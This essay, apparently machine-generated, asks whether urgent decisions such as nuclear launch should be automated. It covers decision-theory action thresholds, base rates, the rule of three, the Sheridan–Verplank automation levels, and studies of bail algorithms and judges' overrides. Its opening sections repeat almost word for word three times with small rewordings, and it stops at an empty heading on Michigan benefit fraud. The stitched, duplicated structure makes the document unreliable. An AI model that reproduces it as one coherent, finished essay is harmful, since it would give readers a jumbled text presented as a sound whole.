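# Whether to automate urgent decisions when a false alarm could be catastrophic

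## When acting on an alarm is worth the risk

Banks, hospitals, airlines and armed forces run systems that detect dangerous events and call for action. Bank software stops card payments that look fraudulent. A defibrillator implanted in a patient's chest shocks the heart when it senses a lethal rhythm. Satellites and radars warn of incoming missiles. All of these systems sometimes raise false alarms, as a Soviet satellite network did in September 1983 when it reported American missiles that did not exist. The person or program that receives an alarm has to act or hold back before anyone can be sure the alarm is real.

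A natural view is that formulas may safely take over many routine decisions, because the errors do little harm and are common enough for people to count and correct. On the same view, nobody should fully automate certain urgent decisions, above all the launch of nuclear weapons, because a false alarm would be catastrophic. This second claim draws a conclusion about who should decide from how bad a mistake would be. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, offers a way to check that inference with little more than school algebra.

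### Four outcomes, and who acts

A decision to act or hold back has four possible outcomes. Acting on a real event is a hit, and failing to act on one is a miss. Acting when the feared event is not happening is a false positive, or false alarm. Holding back when it is not happening is correct inaction, the outcome most warning systems produce nearly all the time.

The base rate is the share of all the situations the system judges in which the event is real. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless situations in which the system acts anyway. This differs from the share of alarms that are false, because when real events are rare, a system with a tiny false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms.

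Engineers usually describe how much a machine does by itself on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces a simplified version. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the human. The middle levels matter most for urgent decisions. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves (a human in the loop). At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts (a human on the loop). If the operator freezes, is confused or has left the room, a level 5 system does nothing, while a level 6 system goes ahead. From level 7 upward the computer acts first and informs people afterwards, if at all.

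A system can have different levels of automation for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Inagaki gives the example of the collision-avoidance system on airliners, which automatically tracks nearby aircraft and works out an escape manoeuvre, then tells the pilots to climb or descend. The pilots should respond within five seconds but may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong, so the system is only at level 4 for choosing an action. A missile-warning network could likewise fully automate detection and leave the launch decision entirely to people.

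### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the event is real, given all the evidence so far. Let F be the cost of a false positive and M the cost of a miss, where each cost is the extra loss compared with making the right choice in the same situation. Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Holding back goes wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

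(1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to **p > F / (F + M)**.

The right-hand side is the action threshold. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same rule with a student who may drop out of university. It assigns a loss of 100 to unnecessary academic support and 1,000 to failing to step in before a dropout, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9%. The university should therefore help a student with a 10% risk of leaving, even though nine out of ten such students would have stayed anyway.

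M covers only the harm that acting would have prevented. If a retaliatory launch would save nobody, M is small however terrible the attack, and the threshold climbs toward certainty. (Deterrence, the hope that a promise to retaliate will stop the attack from ever happening, is a benefit of the policy and does not show up in this calculation about a single launch.)

Somebody also has to supply F and M. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the certainty people need before accepting a hypothesis will "depend on how serious a mistake would be", a judgement that is often moral. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) retells his example, in which a claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin needs stronger evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. I think the need for such judgements is a weak argument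 for keeping a person in charge, because people can settle the values in advance, write them into a rule and let a machine apply it.

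## When acting on an alarm is worth the risk

Banks, hospitals, airlines and armed forces run systems that detect dangerous events and prompt a response. Bank software stops card payments that look fraudulent. An implanted defibrillator shocks a patient's heart when it senses a lethal rhythm. Satellites and radars warn of incoming missiles. All of these systems sometimes raise false alarms. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet satellite network reported American missiles that did not exist. The person or program receiving an alarm has to decide whether to act before anyone can be sure it is real.

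One natural view is that formulas can safely take over many routine decisions, because the errors do little harm and are common enough for people to count and correct. On the same view, nobody should fully automate certain urgent decisions, above all the launch of nuclear weapons, because a false alarm would be catastrophic. This second claim depends on an inference from how bad a mistake would be to who should make the decision. We can check that inference with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, using little more than school algebra.

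### Four outcomes, and who acts

A choice between acting and holding back can turn out in four ways. Acting on a real event is a hit, and failing to act on one is a miss. Acting when there is no real event is a false positive, or false alarm. Holding back when there is no real event is correct inaction, the outcome most warning systems produce nearly all of the time.

The base rate is the share of all situations the system judges in which the event is real. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless situations in which the system acts anyway, which is different from the share of alarms that are false. When real events are rare, even a system with a tiny false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms.

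Engineers often describe how much a machine does by itself on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced in 1978. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces a simplified version. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the human. The middle levels matter most for urgent decisions. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, which is called having a human in the loop. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, which is called having a human on the loop. If the operator freezes or has left the room, a level 5 system does nothing, while a level 6 system goes ahead. From level 7 upward the computer acts first and informs people afterwards, if at all.

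Gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out are separate functions, so one system can automate each to a different level. The collision-avoidance system on airliners, one of Inagaki's examples, automatically works out an escape manoeuvre and then issues an instruction to climb or descend. Pilots should respond within five seconds but may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong, so the choice of action is automated only to level 4. A missile-warning network could likewise automate all detection and leave the launch decision to people.

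### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the event is real, given all the evidence so far. Let F be the cost of a false positive and M the cost of a miss, where each cost is the extra loss compared with making the right choice in the same situation. Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Holding back goes wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

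p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule, with the example of a student who may drop out of university. Giving a student unnecessary academic support costs 100 and failing to help one who then drops out costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9%. The university should therefore help a student with a 10% risk of leaving, even though nine out of ten such students would have stayed without help.

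M covers only the harm that acting would have prevented. If a retaliatory launch would save nobody, M is small however terrible the attack, and the threshold climbs toward certainty. (Deterrence, the hope that a promise to retaliate will stop the attack from ever happening, is a benefit of the policy and does not enter a calculation about a single launch.)

Someone also has to choose values for F and M. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the certainty people need before accepting a hypothesis will "depend on how serious a mistake would be", which is often a moral judgement. In his example, which Kaivanto and Steel (2019) recount in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, it takes stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. People can make such judgements beforehand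 and write them into a rule for a machine to apply, so the need for them is only a weak reason to keep a person in charge at the moment of decision.

Language models don't always apply the rule properly. Yamin and colleagues found that small models often stated a probability and then chose the action that contradicted it, and that some changed their probability when payoffs were added, although the evidence was the same. Targeted training made them much more consistent, and earlier evaluations found the largest models imperfect but fairly coherent. When the researchers removed one or both costs from a problem, the correct response was to report a probability and decline to choose, because no threshold can be set without both costs.

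### How strong the evidence must be

The threshold says how probable the event must be after the alarm. To find out how good the alarm itself must be, one has to bring in the base rate, b. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds: the odds that the event is real after a signal equal the odds before it, b/(1 − b), multiplied by the signal's likelihood ratio. That ratio is how many times more probable the signal is when the event is real than when it is not. The action threshold, also expressed as odds, is F/M. Acting therefore makes sense when:

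likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (1 − b) / b

Two examples show how far apart the answers can lie. All of the inputs are illustrative.

| | Card payment | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, b | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cost of a false positive, F | 5 | 100 × M |
| Cost of a miss, M | 200 | M |
| Action threshold | about 2.4% | about 99% |
| Likelihood ratio needed | about 25 | about 10 million |

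Suppose the bank's software catches 90% of frauds and wrongly stops 2% of honest payments, a likelihood ratio of 45. Out of a million payments, it stops 900 frauds and 19,980 honest purchases. About 96% of its alarms are false, but it is still worth running because the false alarms and missed frauds cost about 120,000 in total, compared with 200,000 if the bank did nothing.

In the catastrophe case, the required ratio of 10 million is the product of a factor of 100, because a false positive is 100 times as harmful as a miss, and a factor of roughly 100,000 from the low base rate. Even if a false positive were no worse than a miss, the alarm would still need a ratio of about 100,000. Kaivanto and Steel make the general point that nobody can set such a threshold without base-rate information, which philosophical discussion of the harms of error had mostly neglected.

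For an alarm that either sounds or stays silent, the likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate. The hit rate cannot exceed 100%, so the false-positive rate in the catastrophe example has to be below one in 10 million. A designer can always lower this rate by requiring a stronger signal, but the alarm will then miss more real events. Kaivanto and Steel illustrate this with a fairly good diagnostic test, whose scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for healthy people and on 2 for sick people. With the cut-off at 1, the test catches 84% of the sick and wrongly flags 16% of the healthy. Moving the cut-off to 2.5 reduces the false-positive rate to about 1% and the hit rate to 31%.

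If we extend that example, a bank with a detector of this quality would set its cut-off at a likelihood ratio of 25 and catch about 27% of frauds. A cut-off at a ratio of 10 million would catch fewer than one real event in a trillion. With such a detector, the best policy for the rare catastrophe is never to act on the signal, whether a general or a computer is reading it.

When a detector only alerts a person, a false alarm takes a little of their attention instead of starting a war. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe note that designers usually set alarms to go off easily, on the assumption that misses do more harm. In their experiments, student pilots flew a tracking task while an imperfect alert warned them of conflicting traffic. When the alert was prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with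 it less (the "cry-wolf" effect) but did better at the tracking task, and the researchers concluded that a ratio of four false alarms to each miss was justified. That is sensible for a warning that a pilot will check, but the same setting becomes dangerous if someone later connects the alarm directly to an irreversible action, because the cut-off was chosen for a different F.

### Comparing a person with a machine

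Nothing so far distinguishes one decider from another. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a criterion that does. It takes the probabilities of misses and false alarms for the human and for the automation, together with the costs and the prior probability of a failure, and favours whichever has the better expected value. In the notation used above, a decider with miss rate m and false-positive rate f has an expected cost per situation of:

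b × m × M + (1 − b) × f × F

When real events are rare, b is tiny and 1 − b is nearly 1, so the second term dominates unless f is tiny too. In the catastrophe example, a given difference in false-positive rates matters about 10 million times as much as the same difference in miss rates. Suppose a machine never misses an attack and an officer misses half of them. The officer is still the better choice if the machine's false-positive rate is higher by more than one in 20 million. If the officer's false-positive rate is higher by that much instead, the machine should decide even if it misses many more attacks.

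The human hit and false-positive rates in this comparison are hard to estimate, partly because they change. *Task Load Dependent Decision Referrals*, a 2025 experiment in which volunteers classified objects on a screen as hostile or not, treated both rates as functions of workload.

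## When acting on an alarm is worth the risk

Banks, hospitals, airlines and armed forces run systems that detect dangerous events and call for action. Bank software stops card payments that look fraudulent. An implanted defibrillator, a device in a patient's chest, shocks the heart when it senses a lethal rhythm. Satellites and radars warn of incoming missiles. All of these systems sometimes raise false alarms. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet satellite network reported American missiles that did not exist. The person or program that receives an alarm has to act or hold back before anyone can be sure the danger is real.

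A natural view is that formulas may safely take over many routine decisions, because the errors do little harm and are common enough for people to count and correct. On the same view, nobody should fully automate certain urgent decisions, above all the launch of nuclear weapons, because a false alarm would be catastrophic. This second claim depends on inferring who should decide from how harmful a mistake would be. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, offers a way to check that inference with little more than school algebra.

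### Four outcomes, and who acts

A choice between acting and holding back has four possible outcomes. Acting on a real event is a hit, and failing to act on one is a miss. Acting when the feared event is not happening is a false positive, or false alarm. Holding back when it is not happening is correct inaction, the outcome most warning systems produce nearly all the time.

The base rate is the share of all situations the system judges in which the event is real. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless situations in which the system acts anyway. When real events are rare, most of a system's alarms can be false even if its false-positive rate is tiny.

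Engineers often describe how much a machine does by itself on a ten-level scale that goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces a simplified version. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the human. The middle levels matter most for urgent decisions. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, which is known as having a human in the loop. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, which is known as having a human on the loop. If the operator freezes or has left the room, a level 5 system does nothing, while a level 6 system goes ahead. From level 7 upward the computer acts first and informs people afterwards, if at all.

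Gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out are separate functions, so one system can automate each to a different level. The collision-avoidance system on airliners, one of Inagaki's examples, automatically works out an escape manoeuvre and tells the pilots to climb or descend. They should respond within five seconds but may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong, so the system reaches only level 4 for choosing an action. A missile-warning network could likewise automate all detection and leave the launch decision to people.

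### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the event is real, given all the evidence so far. Let F be the cost of a false positive and M the cost of a miss, where each cost is the extra loss compared with making the right choice in the same situation. Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Holding back goes wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

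p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule and illustrates it with a student who may drop out of university. Unnecessary academic support counts as a loss of 100 and failing to step in before a dropout as a loss of 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9%. The university should therefore help a student with a 10% risk of leaving, even though nine out of ten such students would have stayed without help.

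M covers only the harm that acting would have prevented. If a retaliatory launch would save nobody, M is small however terrible the attack, and the threshold climbs toward certainty. (Deterrence, the hope that a promise to retaliate will stop the attack from ever happening, is a benefit of the policy and does not enter a calculation about a single launch.)

Somebody also has to supply F and M. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the certainty people need before accepting a hypothesis will "depend on how serious a mistake would be", and judging how serious a mistake is often means making a moral judgement. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, recount his example that it takes stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. This is a weak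 reason to keep a person in charge at the moment of decision, since people can settle the values beforehand, write them into a rule and let a machine apply it.

Testing is needed to show whether the machine applies the rule properly. Yamin and colleagues found that small language models often stated a probability and then chose the action that contradicted it. The models also changed their probabilities when payoffs were added, although the evidence was the same. Targeted training made them much more consistent. In earlier evaluations, the largest models were fairly coherent, though imperfect. When the researchers removed one or both costs from some problems, the correct response was to report a probability and decline to choose, because there is no threshold unless both costs are given.

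### How strong the evidence must be

The threshold fixes how probable the event must be after the alarm. To find out how good the alarm itself must be, one has to bring in the base rate, b. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds: the odds that the event is real after a signal equal the odds before it, b/(1 − b), multiplied by the signal's likelihood ratio. That ratio is how many times more probable the signal is when the event is real than when it is not. The action threshold, also expressed as odds, is F/M. Acting therefore makes sense when:

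likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (1 − b) / b

Two examples show how far apart the answers can lie. All of the inputs are illustrative.

| | Card payment | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, b | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cost of a false positive, F | 5 | 100 × M |
| Cost of a miss, M | 200 | M |
| Action threshold | about 2.4% | about 99% |
| Likelihood ratio needed | about 25 | about 10 million |

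Suppose the bank's software catches 90% of frauds and wrongly stops 2% of honest payments, a likelihood ratio of 45. Out of a million payments, it stops 900 frauds and 19,980 honest payments. About 96% of its alarms are false, but it is still worth running because the wrongly stopped payments and missed frauds cost about 120,000 in total, compared with 200,000 if the bank did nothing.

In the catastrophe case, the alarm needs a ratio of 10 million because a false positive is 100 times worse than a miss and the low base rate multiplies the requirement by roughly 100,000. Even if a false positive were no worse than a miss, the alarm would need a ratio of about 100,000. Kaivanto and Steel make the general point that nobody can set such a threshold without base-rate information, which philosophers writing about the harms of error had mostly neglected.

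For an alarm that either sounds or stays silent, the likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate. The hit rate cannot exceed 100%, so the false-positive rate in the catastrophe example has to be below one in 10 million. A designer can always lower it by requiring a stronger signal, but the alarm will then miss more real events. Kaivanto and Steel illustrate this with a fairly good diagnostic test, whose scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for healthy people and on 2 for the sick. With the cut-off at 1, the test catches 84% of the sick and wrongly flags 16% of the healthy. Moving the cut-off to 2.5 reduces the false positives to about 1% and the hits to 31%.

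To extend their example, a bank with a detector of this quality would set the cut-off at a likelihood ratio of 25 and catch about 27% of frauds. A cut-off at a ratio of 10 million would catch fewer than one real event in a trillion. With such a detector, the best policy for the rare catastrophe is never to act on its signal, whether a general or a computer is reading the output.

When a detector only alerts a person, a false alarm wastes a little attention rather than starting a war. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), note that designers usually set alarms to go off easily, on the assumption that misses do more harm. Student pilots in their experiments performed a tracking task, similar to flying, while an imperfect alert warned them of conflicting traffic. When the alert was prone to false alarms,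 the pilots complied with it less, which is known as the "cry-wolf" effect. Yet a setting with four false alarms for every miss improved both their accuracy and their tracking. That setting is sensible for a warning that a pilot will check. It becomes dangerous if someone later connects the alarm directly to an irreversible action without changing the cut-off, because the harm from a false alarm (F) is then much greater.

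### Comparing a person with a machine

Nothing so far distinguishes one decider from another. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a criterion that does. It takes the probabilities of misses and false alarms for the human and for the automation, together with the costs and the prior probability of a failure, and the choice goes to whichever has the better expected value. In the notation used above, a decider with miss rate m and false-positive rate f has an expected cost per situation of:

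b × m × M + (1 − b) × f × F

When real events are rare, b is tiny and 1 − b is nearly 1, so the false-positive term dominates unless f is tiny too. In the catastrophe example, a given difference in false-positive rates matters about 10 million times as much as the same difference in miss rates. An officer who misses half of all attacks is therefore a better choice than a machine that misses none if the machine's false-positive rate is higher by more than one in 20 million. Likewise, if the officer's false-positive rate is higher by more than that, the machine should decide even if it misses half of the attacks and the officer misses none.

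Human error rates are hard to estimate, partly because they can change with workload. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes an experiment in which volunteers classified objects on a screen as hostile or not. The referral policy it tests treats their hit and false-positive rates as functions of workload. Volunteers who followed the instructions perfectly would have had a hit rate of 87% and a false-positive rate of 4.6%. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 19, which is lower than even the card payment requires.

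Requiring approval from a person who cannot respond in time to prevent the harm means never acting, which gives a miss rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero. That policy would be absurd for a defibrillator, but it may be right for the rare catastrophe, because never acting is better than using any machine whose false-positive rate is above one in 10 million.

In *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (2016), Vasant Dhar, a professor of information systems at New York University, offers managers a simpler map of decisions. Its two axes are predictability, meaning how much better than chance the best systems perform, and cost per error. An upward-sloping "automation frontier" shows that the more serious an error is, the better the predictions must be before a machine takes over. Online advertising and high-frequency trading fall below the line because individual errors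 do little harm, even though predictions are mediocre. Dhar put diabetes prediction above it because the systems of the time still produced too many false positives and false negatives, and he argued that this was why doctors stayed involved.

The map fits the first half of the common view well, but it has two gaps for urgent decisions. Its single cost axis merges F and M, which move the threshold in opposite directions. Its frontier also compares the machine with a standard of acceptable error, whereas Sheridan and Parasuraman compare it with the person who would otherwise decide, who may do worse than the machine. Dhar separately argues for preferring people because they can extend common sense to bizarre cases, where nobody knows what the machine has learned.

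A system can decide the clear cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) examines kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, nearly 30% of which never reach a patient. Officials can offer a hard-to-place kidney out of sequence, which may save it but passes over people higher on the waiting list. The study treats doing this needlessly as half as bad as risking a discarded organ, so an out-of-sequence offer is justified when the chance of discard is above one in three. The system decides a case only when the uncertainty in its estimate could not change the preferred action. It decided 93.5% of 21,574 test cases and deferred the rest. The deferred cases went to a more complex model instead of a human reviewer, so the study does not show whether people would have handled them better.

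Handing uncertain cases to people also changes how they behave. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians treated simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. Withholding the AI's uncertain predictions reduced the harm from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, but clinicians then left more patients without a treatment they needed.

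### Error rates too small to measure

All of these comparisons require error rates, and for rare catastrophes the required rates are too small to observe. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, this shows, at 95% confidence, only that its error rate is below about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, comes from setting the chance of no errors in n trials, (1 − q)^n, to 5% and solving for q, the probability of an error on each trial. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. After 100 such operations, the true death rate could still be as high as 3%.

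A tester would therefore need about 30 million error-free trials to show that a false-positive rate is below one in 10 million. At one realistic trial a day, that would take about 82,000 years. Simulation can supply that many trials, but only for the kinds of false alarm its designers thought of. A bank can measure its false-positive rate directly, because it sees thousands of honest payments and can count how many it stops.

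The limit of 3/n is a ceiling, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative upper limits can backfire in later decision calculations, and recommends using all the available information about the likely rate: "It is better to be candid than conservative." Suppose an officer has made 1,000 recorded decisions and a machine 100, all of them correct. The ceilings on their error rates are 0.3% and 3%, but the tenfold gap reflects only the length of their records. The rule also applies to people, since nobody has watched human crews face 30 million realistic false attacks.

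### From a high threshold to a human decision

A high F raises the action threshold for any decider, and a low base rate means more evidence is needed to reach it. Neither is a reason to prefer a person, because a program can wait for 99% certainty while a frightened officer can act on much less. Reserving the decision for a person therefore needs a separate justification based on what the person adds.

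Independent evidence could help justify acting on an alarm. If two signals do not fail for the same reasons, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two alarms with a ratio of about 3,200 each would together reach 10 million. But if one fault triggers both alarms in one out of every 100,000 harmless situations, the combined ratio cannot exceed 100,000, however good each alarm is otherwise. An officer therefore adds little by studying the same satellite data on a screen, but a great deal by telephoning a separate radar station. A program with a link to that radar might do the same.

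Having time to check an alarm adds an option between acting at once and not acting. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out that a doctor who can order a test faces two thresholds instead of one. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test first in between. An automated system has a similar middle option if a person can investigate during the time window. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI models that write, defend and attack software, compares the window with the time a competent person needs for review. If the window is shorter, a person can't approve each action, so the choice is between letting the machine act and not automating.

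Leaving the decision to a person could also be justified when the machine's error rate cannot be measured, but only if there is some reason to think the person's errors are rarer than the machine's, or at least different. Human control is therefore most valuable when the person has evidence the machine lacks and enough time to use it. Defibrillators, aircraft, air-defence batteries and missile-warning centres differ widely in whether people have that evidence or time.

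## Routine decisions made by formula: bail and benefit fraud

Judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, and benefits offices decide whether claimants lied about their earnings. These decisions are repeated for thousands of people a year. If formulas are safe for any decisions, they should be safe for these, because mistakes happen often enough for people to count them, and there is usually time to correct them.

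A common argument for the formula is that it leaves fewer exceptions than human processing does. The exceptions that matter for this argument are cases that someone decided wrongly or had to correct later. Many offices instead count every case that the software passes to staff, which measures workload. Errors can rise while that count falls, since a program that closes every file itself passes nothing to staff and may still decide most cases wrongly.

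Andrew Keane Woods makes the general case for automating in the law review article *Robophobia*. Woods thinks the crucial question is whether an algorithm outperforms the current way of doing the job, and that people rarely ask it. Patients, for example, prefer a human diagnosis even after hearing that the computer's is more effective. The current way is often easy to outperform, because people make many ordinary decisions in a hurry and with little information.

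### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the comparison between experts and formulas its standard form in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht explains its terms in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025). The question must have only a few possible answers, as when a parole board asks whether a prisoner will break parole. The expert and the formula receive the same information. The expert weighs it informally, while the formula follows fixed steps based on how often each outcome occurred in similar past cases. Meehl concluded that on these terms the formula would never do worse than the expert.

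In an early study from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner in Illinois, such as age, type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, scored each one 0 or 1, and added them up. He then compared predictions based on the totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists about 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 86% for the totals. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for the totals. Burgess's method thus did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction, though it gave an answer for every man and the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

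Later reviews found the same pattern on a larger scale. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average, regardless of the experts' experience. According to Recht's summary, formulas were clearly better in 46% of the comparisons, experts in under 6%, and the two were close in the remaining 48%. A close result still favours the formula if it is cheaper.

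In the eight studies that experts won, they consistently had more data than the formula, according to course notes from the University of Minnesota. But more data did not always help them. Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews.

### Why the formula wins on average

Recht argues that the method of scoring almost guarantees this result. Sort past cases into groups that look identical in the data, and let q be the share of a group in which the event happened. The policy that does less harm on average is to act on everyone in the group if q is above a threshold and on nobody if it is below. The threshold depends only on the harms of a false positive and a miss. If q is known, nobody working from the same data can do better on average, so an expert who treats identical-looking cases differently can at best match the rule. In practice,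 the formula has to estimate q from past cases, so its performance also depends on future cases resembling past ones.

Experts usually reply that they notice things the data leave out. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put his chance of going this Friday at almost zero. Meehl accepted this, and proposed counting how often experts are right when they think they have spotted a broken leg. Overriding a formula's yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if the expert is right in more than half of the cases overridden. If the formula is right 90% of the time, an expert who overrides it at random will be right in only 10% of those cases.

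Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. Recht adds that formulas become less accurate as populations change. Some medical risk scores become ineffective within years but stay in use for decades.

### The New York bail study

Bail decisions in New York City come close to meeting Meehl's conditions. State law requires judges to consider only whether a defendant will return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of 758,027 people arrested in the city between 2008 and 2013 to train a program to estimate each defendant's risk of failing to appear. The program used information available to the judge, such as the criminal record and the current charge, and was tested on cases not used in training. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the program ranked as the riskiest 1%. Of those released,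 56.3% failed to appear.

Comparing the program with the judges over all defendants is harder, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The judge may have jailed someone for a good reason that the records leave out, such as something said in court. The program would then underestimate the risk of releasing that person.

The first way round this problem is to consider only additional jailings. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Researchers can therefore start with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, since those defendants' behaviour is on record, and ask which of them a stricter judge should have jailed next. The stricter judges raised the jailing rate by 13.0 percentage points and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. If they had jailed people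 in the program's order of risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by raising the rate only 6.3 points, or a 32.9% reduction by raising it the full 13.0.

A complete re-ranking would also release some people whom judges had jailed. To simulate that, the researchers filled in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records. At the judges' own jailing rate, the program's choices led to about 25% fewer failures to appear. Alternatively, courts could use the program to jail about 42% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. These larger figures assume that jailed and released people with similar records behave alike, but Kleinberg and colleagues found qualitatively similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about hidden differences. A suitable re-ranking also reduced racial disparities in jailing. Still, these are simulations, and the researchers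 expected courts to use such programs to advise judges, who might not follow the advice.

Perhaps the most telling result comes from a second program, trained to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Releasing people in the order this program favoured worked much better than the judges' own choices. The program had learned everything from the judges, but it left out influences that varied from case to case and weren't in the records, such as a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance. On balance, those influences made the judges' decisions worse.

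Not every formula performs this well. American courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 variables, for over a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

### When officials override the formula

Courts that use risk scores generally let the judge overrule them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how these overrides affect accuracy in bail decisions. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% did better.

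Ashesh Rambachan used a different test and estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, Courthouse News reported. The two figures do not conflict, because his is a minimum and concerns judges' ordinary decisions rather than their overrides.

Both results make it hard to argue that letting every judge override the formula improves accuracy. A court could do better by recording each override and its outcome, then leaving the power only with the judges who use it well. This applies Meehl's advice about broken legs to individual judges. It has the same difficulty as the bail study, because when an override sends someone to jail, the court can't observe what that person would have done if released.

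The effect also depends on what officials see. Clinicians in the 2025 experiment on automation bias left more patients untreated when the AI withheld its uncertain predictions. Sending hard cases to a person can therefore change which exceptions occur, as well as how many.

### What an average leaves out

A formula that makes fewer mistakes overall can still be unfair to a particular person, who gains nothing from the improved average. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of a skilled driver who pays more for insurance because other people crash the same model of sports car. The driver wants the insurer to judge them as an individual.

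The chapter recounts a good reply from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. An insurer cannot estimate anyone's risk without comparing them with other people. Even a driver who installs a tracking device gets a price based on how often others with similar driving data have crashed. A driver who objects to being compared with others is really complaining that the insurer ignored relevant information.

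I find the objection stronger in that form, because software often prevents people from adding information they could easily supply. One American system for allocating home care asked whether the applicant had any foot problems. An assessor answered no for one applicant because the applicant was an amputee. A human reader would have corrected this at once, but the form had no space for the explanation. This supports letting people be heard before a decision takes effect. It does not show that a person should make every decision, and having an official look only at the same form would not resolve the objection.

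The chapter also distinguishes programs that learn a rule from outcomes, as the bail program did, from programs that apply a rule officials wrote by hand. Meehl's evidence is about formulas built from records of past cases. A handwritten rule may never have been tested against outcomes, even though it looks just as mechanical to the person it affects.

### How Michigan turned a mismatch into fraud

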